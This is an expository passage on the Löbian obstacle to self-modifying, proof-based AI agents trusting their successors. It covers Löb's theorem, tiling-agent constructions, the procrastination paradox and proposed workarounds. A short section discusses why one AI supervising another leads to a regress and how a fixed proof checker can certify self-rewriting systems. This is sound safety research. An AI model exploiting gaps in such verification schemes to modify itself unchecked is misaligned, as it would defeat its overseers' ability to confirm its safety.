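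Real computers are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier could in principle check every state of one fixed machine, although this can take far too long because a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. For all finite machines at once, the paper relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. It also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification and concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the next change.

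These theorems show that no method works for every system, but some general systems can still be certified. Suppose the `search` part of the register program can run any computation and rewrite itself without limit, but can't alter the two lines that check and write the answer. The parent can then prove once that the program will never write a wrong pair, even if it keeps finding answers faster and by new methods.

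Gumbau Mezquita discusses designs of this kind, including programs that must carry a proof of their own safety, and regards them as sacrifices because they restrict how the system may change. That sacrifice may be small if the restriction protects only the checker. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to specify "safe" as precisely as "sum 8 and product 12".

The paper also rejects having one AI supervise another, arguing that a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general and therefore needs its own supervisor. A proof checker avoids this regress because it can confirm proofs it could never have found. The argument is stronger when the supervisor must weigh uncertain evidence, because it may then need to be nearly as capable as the system it supervises.

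## Trust by proof and the obstacle from Löb's theorem

To rely on a small proof checker, a parent has to believe that a statement is true whenever the checker accepts a proof of it. A parent that acts only on proof also has to prove this, which it can't do if the checker uses the parent's own proof system, even if the checker has no bugs.

### Formal systems and soundness

A *formal system* consists of a precise language, a set of starting statements called *axioms*, and rules for deriving new statements. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. A computer can check a proof without interpreting the statements.

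*Peano arithmetic*, or PA, is the standard formal system for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has symbols for addition, for multiplication and for the next number after *x*, written S(*x*). Two of its axioms define addition: *x* + 0 = *x*, and *x* + S(*y*) = S(*x* + *y*). Since 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)), PA can prove that 1 + 1 = 2 in two steps:

S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)).

PA also has axioms for *induction*. If a statement holds for 0, and holds for *n* + 1 whenever it holds for *n*, then it holds for every number.

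These axioms mention only numbers, but PA can also express facts about programs and proofs. A text file can be read as one long number, so a statement about numbers can describe what a program writes or whether a list of lines is a valid proof. Kurt Gödel introduced this kind of coding in 1931. For any statement φ in PA's language, the claim that some number encodes a PA proof of φ is itself a statement of arithmetic. Logicians write this claim as □φ and read it as "φ is provable".

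Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes □φ, a sentence that can appear as a line in one of PA's own proofs, from the similar expression PA ⊢ φ, a statement made from outside PA that a proof of φ exists.

A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition. In symbols, PA is sound if

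□φ → φ for every φ,

where the arrow means "if … then". Mathematicians almost universally accept that PA is sound, and stronger systems such as standard set theory can prove it. The difficulty arises for an agent that reasons in PA and needs to prove it there.

### An agent that acts only on proof

The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve its goal or leave things undisturbed. It accepts any plan it has proved good enough, and doesn't estimate probabilities or look for the best plan.

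In the register example, let Safe(*a*) mean that act *a* leaves the registers either unchanged or holding two numbers with sum 8 and product 12. If *a* writes *x* and *y*, this comes down to *x* + *y* = 8 and *x* × *y* = 12. Building a successor is an act too, so the parent has to prove Safe(build) first. Suppose the parent and the successor both reason in PA and follow the same rule. The parent might argue like this:

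1. The successor carries out an act *a* only if it has found a PA proof of Safe(*a*). The parent can establish this by reading the successor's program.
2. So if the successor carries out *a*, then □Safe(*a*). If the successor has found a proof, a proof exists.
3. If □Safe(*a*), then Safe(*a*). **This line requires the parent to prove its own system sound.**
4. So every act the successor carries out is safe. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
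5. If the successor never acts, the registers stay as they are.
6. So Safe(build). The successor will either act safely or do nothing.

The argument satisfies the Vingean principle, because the parent doesn't need to know which numbers the successor will write. PA can prove every step except line 3.

A successor that tests its answer directly doesn't need line 3. The search program in the previous section adds and multiplies its two numbers before it writes them, so the parent only has to prove something about sums and products. This works when the successor can finish the relevant calculation before it acts. But when a successor considers building its own successor, it has to know, for example, that the new program will never write a wrong pair, however long it runs. No such calculation can show this, so the successor needs a proof.

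### Löb's theorem

Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability. As *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) recounts, the logician Leon Henkin later asked about sentences that assert their own provability, and Martin Hugo Löb answered him with a more general theorem:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself.

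The 10¹⁰⁰th prime number, for example, must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove the statement "if PA proves that it ends in 7, then it ends in 7" only if PA can prove that the number ends in 7, even though accepting the statement doesn't commit anyone to an answer. If PA could prove the matching statement for each of the four digits, it would also prove that the number ends in all four.

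Löb's proof resembles an old paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence claims. So it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

The proof replaces "true" with "provable". By a method closely related to quines, Gödel's coding gives a sentence L for which PA proves

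L ↔ (□L → φ),

where ↔ means that each side implies the other. The proof also uses three facts about provability:

- If PA proves X, it also proves □X, because it can check the proof of X.
- PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y), because joining a proof of X → Y to a proof of X gives a proof of Y.
- PA proves □X → □□X. This is the fact about checking proofs, proved inside PA.

Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then it can prove each of these lines in turn:

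1. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
2. L → (□L → φ). This is one direction of the equivalence that defines L.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)). PA has proved line 2, so it can prove that line 2 is provable.
4. □L → □(□L → φ). If L is provable, so is anything that provably follows from L.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ). The same step works for the conditional inside the brackets.
6. □L → □□L. If L is provable, PA can prove that it is.
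7. □L → □φ. Line 6 supplies the □□L that line 5 needs.
8. □L → φ. By line 7, a proof of L gives a proof of φ, and by line 1 a proof of φ makes φ true.
9. L. Line 8 is exactly the condition to which L is equivalent.
10. □L. PA has now proved L, so it can prove that L is provable.
11. φ. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

The assumption enters only at line 8. Lines 2 to 7 hold for any φ at all, including false ones.

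Let φ be the statement that writing 3 and 4 is safe. Line 3 of the parent's argument has to cover every act, including this one, so the parent would have to prove that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA would then also prove φ, and hence that 3 + 4 = 8. Since PA proves that 3 + 4 = 7, PA would be inconsistent. The parent can prove line 3 for the correct pair, 2 and 6, but only because it can prove directly that the pair is safe. The parent can therefore rely on the successor's proof only for acts it can prove safe without that proof.

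Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, as Levine notes. A proof that □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 would prove that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that an inconsistent theory can prove everything, including its own consistency, so the proof the parent lacks would give it little reassurance. The parent's rule still doesn't let it act without that proof.

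Sometimes PA *can* prove □φ → φ for a useful φ that nobody has proved yet. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays a game where each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a PA proof that its opponent will cooperate. Let φ be "both programs cooperate" when FairBot plays against a copy of itself. If a proof of φ exists, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and both will cooperate, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem PA then proves φ, and they cooperate. This works because the programs act on the proof, so finding it makes φ true, which wouldn't happen with a proof that 3 and 4 are the right numbers.

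Real machines can search only through proofs up to some length, but this limit doesn't by itself remove the problem. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

### Only weaker successors

A parent with a stronger proof system than its successor can complete the argument. Let PA+1 be PA together with axioms stating that PA is sound. A parent that reasons in PA+1 has line 3 as an axiom and can approve a successor that reasons in PA.

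But it can't approve one that reasons in PA+1, because Löb's theorem applies to PA+1 as well as to PA. A successor with a stronger system is no easier to approve, because that system would prove everything PA+1 proves, and a proof that it is sound would also show that PA+1 is sound.

This is the *Löbian obstacle*. Let PA+2 add the soundness of PA+1, and so on. If the first parent reasons in PA+1,000, its successor can reason in PA+999 at most, and the thousandth successor can use only PA. That agent can still fill registers, but it can't approve a successor that uses all of PA. It could build one with a weaker form of induction, and this could continue for a while, with each successor losing more reasoning ability.

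Starting from an infinite level doesn't help. Suppose the first parent's system includes the soundness of PA+*n* for every finite *n*. It can approve a successor at any finite level, perhaps PA+1,000,000,000,000, but it has to pick one, and each later successor must be at a lower level than its parent. Logicians can extend the hierarchy much further by numbering its levels with *ordinals*, which continue past the finite numbers, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

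With each step down, the successor can also prove less. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching hydra, which grows new ones in response. The player eventually wins, whatever order they cut the heads in. PA can prove this for hydras of any one given height, but not for all heights at once. PA+1 can prove the general result because it can rely on PA's separate proofs all being correct. A successor that has dropped from PA+1 to PA could no longer approve a plan that depended on the general result.

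Adding a system's *own* soundness as an axiom avoids the countdown but makes the system inconsistent. Let PA\* contain PA and, for every φ, the axiom "if PA\* proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, PA\* proves every φ, so a parent that used it could approve any successor but could also prove that writing 3 and 4 is safe. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) tried letting agents assume that future versions with the same proof system reason correctly. They found that this seemingly reasonable assumption was too powerful and could justify terrible decisions. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes work on the obstacle as a search for conditions under which an agent can reason about its successors without inconsistency or conservatism.

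### Why an exact copy is no easier to approve

The obstacle remains even when the successor is an exact copy. Suppose the parent has compared the two programs bit by bit, on perfect hardware and with tools it has somehow verified, and has established that the copy reasons in PA and acts only on proof. This gives it lines 1 and 2 of the argument. Line 3 concerns PA, the system in which the parent itself reasons, and comparing the programs can't show whether PA is sound.

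The parent could prove anything the copy can prove, and PA can prove this. But that still gives the parent only □Safe(*a*), and it needs Safe(*a*).

The parent doesn't have this problem with a proof it can see. If the copy sends back a finished proof that 2 and 6 are the right numbers, the parent can check each line and accept the conclusion. A commenter on *AI reflection problem* explains that for any particular list of lines, the system can prove "if this is a proof of P, then P". To approve the copy in advance, the parent would need to prove this for every proof the copy might find, all at once, and by Löb's theorem it can't. The parent also can't check the proofs of a copy on a distant machine that has no way to send them back.

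The parent acts on its own proofs because that is its rule, though it has never proved that they are sound. If it keeps running, it will write 2 and 6 as soon as it has proved that pair safe. Oddly, it can't approve an identical program that would do the same thing for the same reason.

In this case, the parent has verified the copy and knows that the copying process worked perfectly, so the claim that it must trust the process because it can't verify the result doesn't apply. An outsider who accepts that PA is sound could approve both the parent and the copy.

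### Four aims

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out four things that a proof-based agent ought to be able to do and that Löb's theorem makes difficult:

- *Indefinite tiling:* an agent can approve a successor with an equally strong proof system, which can approve another, and so on without limit.
- *Coherent general belief:* if an agent proves that it can prove A(*n*) for each number *n*, it can also prove that A(*n*) holds for every *n*.
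- *Reflective trust:* an agent can act on the knowledge that it could prove A, without first producing the proof.
- *Naturalistic trust:* an agent can use what another machine in its surroundings has proved, once it has established that the machine reasons as it does itself.

The countdown from PA+1,000 shows that the straightforward design can't tile indefinitely. The hydra game shows that PA also lacks coherent general belief. PA can prove that, for each height, it has a proof that the hydra is defeated, but it can't prove that hydras of all heights are defeated.

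In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver shows that no consistent system of the usual kind that includes PA can be coherent in this sense. Let A(*g*) mean "*g* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". The system can reason as follows about any number *g*. If *g* doesn't encode such a proof, a finite calculation will confirm this, so A(*g*) is provable. If *g* does encode one, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(*g*). The system can therefore prove that A(*g*) is provable for every *g*. If it could conclude from this that A(*g*) holds for every *g*, it would have proved its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem. So an agent can't have general beliefs of this kind and reason consistently, at least as Weaver states the aim.

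Reflective trust matters when a proof is too long to write out. An agent might have a one-page argument that a proof of Safe(*a*) exists, and even a program that would generate it. But printing the proof could take longer than the age of the universe. The agent knows that it could prove the act safe in principle, but its rule doesn't let it act.

Weaver illustrates naturalistic trust with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorms for it. The assistant reasons in the same system and reports when it has proved that an act is safe. The machine can then conclude that the act is *provably* safe. But although it knows the proof will pass a check, it can't conclude that the act is safe until it retrieves the proof and checks every line, which defeats much of the purpose of having an assistant.

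One response is to change the rule so that a proof that a proof exists is enough. Weaver considers this, and the post *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) makes a related suggestion.

### The thesis advisor's theorem

Benja Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (December 2013) gives a reason to think that the agent's refusal to trust its assistant is partly right, rather than just a defect of formal logic.

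In Fallenstein's parable, a young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem. When you ask for the proof, she says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor. She has carefully established that her advisor uses exactly the same system of reasoning as she does and states only theorems the advisor has checked. But the advisor heard it from her own advisor, after making the same careful checks. The story's world has no beginning and the chain of advisors goes back forever, so everyone in it has a justification for believing the theorem even though nobody has ever proved it.

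If "somebody who reasons exactly as I do has proved it" were always a good enough reason to accept a statement, a chain like this could pass on any statement, even 0 = 1, with every step following the rule. PA doesn't allow this, because another system's proof of a theorem is enough only when PA can prove that system sound, and such a system has to be weaker than PA. The advisor would then need a weaker system than her student, and her own advisor a weaker one still. Fallenstein expects that such a chain must end after finitely many steps, at somebody who actually proved the statement.

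On this view, any repair has to make something decrease along the chain, though not necessarily the strength of the proof system. It could be a counter that each person passes on, recording how many people are between them and the original proof.

Fallenstein argues that this story is relevant even though the real world had a beginning and so could not contain such a chain of advisors. Ordinary mathematics can describe infinite worlds, and PA or set theory can formalise that mathematics. If an agent's rule of trust would lead to 0 = 1 in an infinite world, as it does for PA\*, then someone could turn the story into a formal proof of a contradiction, and that proof would also be valid in a finite world.

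A line of successors has a problem similar to the parable's, but it runs forwards in time instead of backwards. If a parent is allowed to leave the registers unfilled because it has proved that its successor will fill them, the successor is allowed to do the same, and the registers could stay at 0 forever.

### How the problem arose

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof checker. In an October 2004 mailing-list thread, *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky argued that before the machine could install a new proof checker, it would have to prove that a statement is true whenever the new checker accepts it.

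Others on the list thought this requirement was too strong. Ben Goertzel suggested proving only that whenever the new checker accepts P, either P is true or the old checker would have accepted it too. Wei Dai pointed out that the purpose of a new prover is speed, so the machine only needs to prove that the new one accepts exactly the same theorems as the old one. An exact copy would pass this test trivially.

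Yudkowsky replied that doing the same thing faster isn't always an improvement. If a machine's program repeatedly presses a button that gives the machine the equivalent of a painful electric shock, doubling the program's speed doubles the rate of shocks. To count a faster checker as an improvement, the machine has to assume that the current one works, which is again the missing premise. He sketched a design that would test new checkers separately, and only for agreement with the old one, but it would leave parts of the machine permanently fixed. Wei Dai proposed getting the same effect by choosing the machine's axioms carefully. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this, since he had never come across a formal system for proving things about expected utility.

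Yudkowsky returned to the problem in his 2011 Singularity Summit talk. *AI reflection problem*, a later forum post, stated the obvious principle, □P → P for every P, and noted that adding it to a system makes every statement provable.

In the discussion, one commenter questioned whether an AI needs to rewrite its prover at all. A fixed outer program could search for proofs that a new inner program would do better than the current one, and replace only the inner program. This would allow a great deal of improvement without the outer program having to prove its own soundness. But the inner program acts in the world where the outer program runs, so it might damage or alter the outer program. The proposal also does little for a parent that sends a copy to a distant machine, because the copy needs its own outer program, and the parent has to decide whether to trust what that program will approve.

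According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined their results at a workshop with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano in November 2012, and at a second workshop in April 2013.

Michael Roy Ames had raised a more basic objection in the 2004 thread. Ames pointed out that people act despite a reasonable amount of doubt, and saw no reason why an AI should demand complete proof, especially when it can test its conclusions against the world. This is a good objection to the proof-based agent as a model of any real system. One answer, from the discussion of Fallenstein's parable, is that an AI would probably still use deductive logic to reason about another AI's source code, even if it needed probabilities to allow for faulty hardware.

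Giving up formal proofs doesn't by itself remove the problem, either. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a "mechanical mind", whose beliefs a computer program could list one by one. Löb's theorem applies to the collection of everything that follows from those beliefs together with PA. If this collection contains "if A follows from my beliefs, then A", it also contains A. So if the collection is consistent, the mind can't believe, for every A, that A is true if it follows from its beliefs.

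Schwarz's argument applies to all-or-nothing beliefs. An agent with degrees of confidence could build a successor because it is 99.9% sure that the successor reasons well. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* takes a similar approach, requiring only that the parent's trust in its successor be approximately right over a limited period.

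## Ways around the obstacle within formal logic

Fallenstein's parable of the advisors suggests that something has to decrease along a chain of agents that trust one another, though it could be something less valuable than their ability to reason. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper contains two constructions that use this idea. In both, each agent can approve the next in an endless chain, and every agent can reason with at least the full strength of Peano arithmetic (PA).

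### A chain with no last link

In the countdown from PA+1,000, each agent trusts only the system one level down, and the levels run out. The first construction numbers its theories upwards instead, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and attaches a condition to each theory's trust in the next. Let Clear(*n*) mean that the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard set theory, which is much stronger than PA. The theory Tₙ consists of PA and, for every φ, the axiom

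Clear(*n*) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ),

where □ₙ₊₁φ means that Tₙ₊₁ proves φ. Each theory mentions the next, but this isn't circular. By the same trick that makes quines possible, one short program can print the axioms of Tₙ for any *n*.

An agent that reasons in T₅ can check, by a finite calculation, that 5 does not encode a contradiction in ZFC. It can then prove from its axioms that T₆ is sound, which is the step the parent in the previous section couldn't prove. This proof lets the agent approve a successor that reasons in T₆, and that successor can approve one that reasons in T₇.

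To see why the theories are consistent, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent and that some number N encodes the contradiction. The condition in T_N then fails, so its extra axioms have no effect and T_N is as sound as PA. T_{N−1} adds only the true statement that T_N is sound, so it is sound too, and repeating this step shows that T₀ is sound. This argument works within ZFC, so ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.

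Now suppose T₀ were inconsistent. The proof of the contradiction could be checked line by line within ZFC, and ZFC would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is as well. The same argument works for every later theory, because adding extra lines to one proof of a contradiction gives proofs with larger code numbers.

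Unfortunately, every one of these theories also proves that ZFC is inconsistent. The argument is short:

1. Let Uₙ be Tₙ with the added assumption that ZFC is consistent. Uₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so Tₙ₊₁ can't prove the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent. That means Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, and Uₙ has proved it.
2. Let D be the statement that at least one of the U theories is consistent. Each of them proves D, by step 1.
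3. Take PA with D as an extra axiom. It can reason that some Uₙ is consistent, and that this Uₙ contains PA and proves D. So PA with D proves that PA with D is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, PA with D is therefore inconsistent, so PA refutes D. None of the U theories is consistent, which means that every Tₙ proves ZFC inconsistent.

An agent in this chain therefore believes that some number fails the condition, and that the agent with that number will be unable to trust a successor. It can't identify that agent because, for each particular number, it can prove that the condition holds. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians think, no number fails the condition and the chain never ends, so the agents are consistent but have a false belief about their descendants.

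### Trust for κ steps

Fallenstein's construction avoids the false belief and lets every agent use the same theory, Tκ. The symbol κ stands for some whole number that the theory never specifies. Tκ consists of PA and, for every φ, the axiom

□κφ → (κ > 0 → φ[κ−1]),

where □κφ means that Tκ proves φ, and φ[κ−1] is φ with κ−1 written wherever φ has κ. In words, if Tκ proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of κ−1, unless κ is already 0.

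In the register example, the parent's rule could be to act only after proving that no wrong setting will occur in the next κ decisions, including the present one. Suppose it considers building a successor with the same theory and the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the successor will act only if it has proved that its act is harmless for κ decisions, and the axiom lets the parent conclude that the act is harmless for κ−1. The parent's own decision writes nothing in the registers, so it adds one more harmless decision and brings the total to κ. The parent can therefore approve the successor, and the successor can approve another by the same argument.

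The theory is sound in a strong sense, because its theorems are true whichever number κ stands for. The proof is by induction. If κ is 0, the extra axioms hold automatically, since κ > 0 is false. Suppose all the theorems are true when κ is 7. Then any φ that Tκ proves is true of 7, which is what the axiom requires when κ is 8. So the axioms, and therefore the theorems, are true for 8 as well, and the same step works for every number. An outsider can conclude that no wrong setting will *ever* occur, since for any number of decisions, some value of κ covers them.

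The agent itself can't draw that conclusion. It can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, because its theorems must also be true when κ is 0. Its designers can't fix this by adding κ > 0 as an axiom, because the theory would then prove its own consistency (take φ to be 0 = 1) and so be inconsistent.

It is odd for an agent to believe that its reasoning is good for κ more steps, because nothing in the world fixes that number, and people who rely on arithmetic don't expect it to stop working after a certain number of uses. The belief is odder still when the agent makes an exact copy of itself. The parent thinks the copy's reasoning is good for κ−1 steps, while the copy, being identical to the parent, thinks its own reasoning is good for κ. Like "my" in "maximise my reward", κ refers to something different when another program uses it.

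### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares give an example which suggests that these oddities are more than a technicality, and that even a cleverer logic would not let agents trust their successors fully. In the example, an agent wants somebody to press a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

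The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Since it trusts its later self's proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, so it can wait. Every later self has the same program and reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed, a result known as the *procrastination paradox*.

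Each agent reasons correctly from its trust in the next, but none of them ever presses the button. A deadline would remove the problem. If the button had to be pressed by step 10, the agent at step 10 would have to press it, and the agent at step 9 could safely rely on that.

An agent that reasons in ZFC does press the button, because it can't prove that its later self's proofs are sound and so can't prove that waiting is good enough. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the solution to the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and warn that any way around the obstacle could bring the paradox back.

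With the chain T₀, T₁, T₂, …, the button again never gets pressed, because each agent can prove the next theory sound and so waits for its successor to act. The agents can be consistent and still expect the button to be pressed because they falsely believe the chain will reach an agent that can't trust its successor and has to press the button itself.

The κ construction avoids this problem if the agent has to prove that the button will be pressed now or within the next κ decisions, where κ acts as an unknown deadline. Since κ might be 0, the agent can't prove that waiting would meet this requirement, so it presses the button. But the same rule also prevents the agent from leaving the button to a perfectly reliable successor that would press it one step later. To permit this, the designers would have to allow some extra time, and the agent would have to check directly that the successor will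 press the button within that time.

Goals about what must never happen are easier to pass on than goals about what must eventually happen. Fallenstein and Soares report another result by Fallenstein that depends on this difference. It is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each can trust the next about statements of the form "for every number *l*, ψ(*l*)", where a calculation can settle ψ(*l*) for any particular *l*. If the surroundings are computable, ψ(*l*) can be "the registers hold no wrong pair at any time up to *l*". The goal that somebody presses the button at some time does not have this form.

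They also show how to put the comparison of two plans into this form, provided that later rewards count for less. They replace a statement about an infinite total with one about every finite stretch of time, allowing for the most that later rewards could add. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, everything after step 100 can add at most about 0.0002 to a total that could reach 10. This discounting also gives the agent a reason not to put off pressing the button, since a later press is worth less.

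### Assertible instead of true

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* changes what an agent has to establish before it acts. Nik Weaver adds a symbol ■ to the agent's language, where ■A means that A is "assertible", or has a perfect rational justification. He includes the axiom A → ■A, on the grounds that anyone who has a justification can recognise it as one. He leaves out the reverse, ■A → A, and doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

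A self-referential sentence shows why the reverse implication, ■A → A, must be dropped. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by the axiom A → ■A, which contradicts what L says. So L is false. If the reverse implication also held, L would not be assertible, because it is false. But that is what L says, so L would also be true. Without the reverse implication, the argument shows only that L is false, which is harmless.

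Weaver proves that a system with this symbol and an axiom stating that its main axioms are assertible can show □A → ■A for every A, meaning that *everything it proves* is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, since the system can't infer A from ■A. Weaver then adds a rule to the agent's program that whenever A would permit an act, ■A permits it too.

An agent with this rule can use its assistant's work. When the assistant reports a proof that writing 2 and 6 is safe, the agent concludes that this statement is assertible and acts on it. The rule also covers general beliefs. If the agent has proved that A(*n*) is provable for each *n*, it can infer that "A(*n*) for every *n*" is assertible, which is enough to act on. The rule also works when the agent has proved "either A is true or A is provable" but can't prove either half. The simpler rule of accepting a proof that a proof exists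 would fail in that case.

The rule would be dangerous if false statements could be assertible. Weaver shows that no false statement of arithmetic is assertible as long as the agent's starting system is sound. Consistency isn't enough, because PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is itself consistent, yet an agent that began with it could prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. So the rule relies on soundness, as the parent's original rule did. The designers must be right that the starting system is sound, though the agent no longer has to prove it.

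All of this concerns an agent that uses another's proofs. Giving another agent permission to *act* is harder. One option is for the parent to keep control of the registers while the second agent only proves theorems and sends them to it, which reduces the problem to the one the new rule already solves. For an agent that modifies itself, Weaver suggests that this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

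That is probably the most practical idea in the paper, but it requires the two agents to stay in contact. A copy on a distant machine with no communication is useless unless it acts on its own.

For agents that do act, Weaver uses a sequence of unspecified numbers, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each one less than the number before it. The first agent acts if it can prove that the goal is assertible to depth κ₁, where depth is the number of nested levels of assertibility (it is assertible that the goal is assertible, and so on). The second agent needs a proof only to depth κ₂, and so on down the sequence. If the first agent knows that the second will act, and will act only on such a proof, it can conclude that the goal is assertible to depth κ₂. Its trust in the second agent's proof adds one more level, which gives the required depth of κ₁.

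Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, so no ordinary numbers fit the whole sequence. The sequence is still consistent, because any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the κs, and suitable numbers always exist for finitely many. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some very large number, and describes the earlier constructions as having a similarly nonstandard flavour. He doubts that the problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it, has a standard solution.

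### Logics without introspection

The proof of Löb's theorem uses the fact that if PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. The corresponding principle for an agent's beliefs is *positive introspection*: if the agent believes A, it believes that it believes A. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Seth Ahrenbach proposes giving up this principle. Standard logics of knowledge combine it with the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also form sentences about itself, Löb's theorem implies that it knows everything, including contradictions.

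Both of the proposed logics keep the principle that knowledge is true and the principle that an agent doesn't believe contradictions. Both give up positive introspection, and also *negative introspection*, by which an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. They differ in what they demand of a belief:

- In the *reasonable* logic, an agent that believes A doesn't believe that it fails to know A. Someone who believes that the registers hold 2 and 6 can't also think "but I don't know that".
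- The *supported* logic gives up this demand for a weaker one. The agent may believe that it doesn't know A, as long as it doesn't *know* that it doesn't know A.

These are plausible descriptions of a modest reasoner, since people often don't know whether they know something. But dropping introspection isn't enough to make the logics consistent, because the sentence "this agent does not know this sentence" still leads to a contradiction. If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, because anything known is true, and so the agent wouldn't know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know it. That is the sentence itself, so the logic has proved it. Both logics also have a rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent does know it.

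This contradiction is a version of a paradox that the philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960, and it does not use introspection. Avoiding it would require restricting that rule, weakening the principle that knowledge is true, or excluding such sentences. Ahrenbach argues that they should not be excluded, because people can reason about them and advanced artificial agents will too.

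It is also unclear whether a proof-based parent could adopt such a logic. A designer can decide that an agent's *beliefs* won't be open to introspection, but can't decide this for proofs in PA, because PA's ability to check its own proofs is a theorem about arithmetic.

### Using sound rules without proving them sound

One can accept all the mathematics and still deny that there is an obstacle. An agent that acts on its own proofs already relies on their being true without having proved that they are. People do the same, and nobody thinks they should stop reasoning until they have proved their logic sound. On this view, a definition of trust that implies that an agent doesn't trust itself must be flawed. Soundness concerns the relation between a formal system and the world, so it is no surprise that the system can't establish it from the inside. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling,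 for example, can reason faultlessly from the rules it has and still be wrong about real games. The agent should start by assuming that its reasoning works, watch what happens, and adapt if it fails, and it should accept another agent's proofs on the same terms as its own.

Defenders of the obstacle reply that the assumption doesn't help the agent. If its designers add the assumption to its formal system as an axiom, the agent can trust the old system but not the new, stronger one, so each successor must again use a weaker system than its parent. If they leave the assumption out of everything the agent uses to make decisions, the agent behaves exactly as before and refuses to build its copy. The parent could accept a finished proof from another agent, but it has to approve that agent before the proofs have been found.

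The objection is right that designers don't need the agent to prove its own soundness. They could add a separate rule that lets it build any successor with exactly the same program. If the designers accept that PA is sound, they can see that no agent in the chain will write a wrong pair. But this changes the agent's rule for acting, which is what the defenders were asking for. The new rule also covers very little, since it doesn't allow a successor with a faster prover. And it lets an agent keep making copies forever without filling the registers.

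James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* presents a more flexible rule. A program is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts some other program as its successor. Its designers want every program in the chain to accept the chocolate. A program counts as "good" if every chain starting from it always accepts chocolate, and the natural design accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor is good. This design can't prove that it is good itself, because it would have to prove that every program it can prove good really is good, and Löb's theorem prevents this.

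Payor redefines a good program as one that accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good in this same sense. The program's own test changes to match, so it accepts exactly the successors it can prove good under the new definition. The revised program therefore meets the second condition trivially. It can prove itself good, so it accepts itself as a successor. It also accepts the original program, which uses the older, stricter test.

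The change works because the parent only has to show that a proof will exist for each new successor, not show in advance that all those proofs are right. To conclude that the whole chain will actually accept chocolate, one must still assume that the proofs are sound. Payor calls the solution brittle. For example, the program rejects a successor that accepts others after proving only that a proof of their goodness exists.

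The same move fails with the button. Suppose a program counts as good if it presses the button or hands over to a provably good successor, and it hands over to itself whenever it can prove itself good. If it had such a proof, it would hand over to a provably good program, itself, and so would be good. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it is good, just as two copies of FairBot can prove that they will cooperate. It then hands over to itself forever without ever pressing the button. Payor's definition suits a condition that every program in the chain has to meet, such as accepting chocolate when asked, but not a job that only one of them has to do.

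### Separate rules for internal and external changes

An agent might also avoid the obstacle by using one rule for changes to itself and another for its other actions. It would still need a proof before writing in the registers, but it could replace its own search routine under a weaker requirement, for instance that the new routine send all its answers through the same unchanged checker. The agent could then improve itself without proving its own logic sound.

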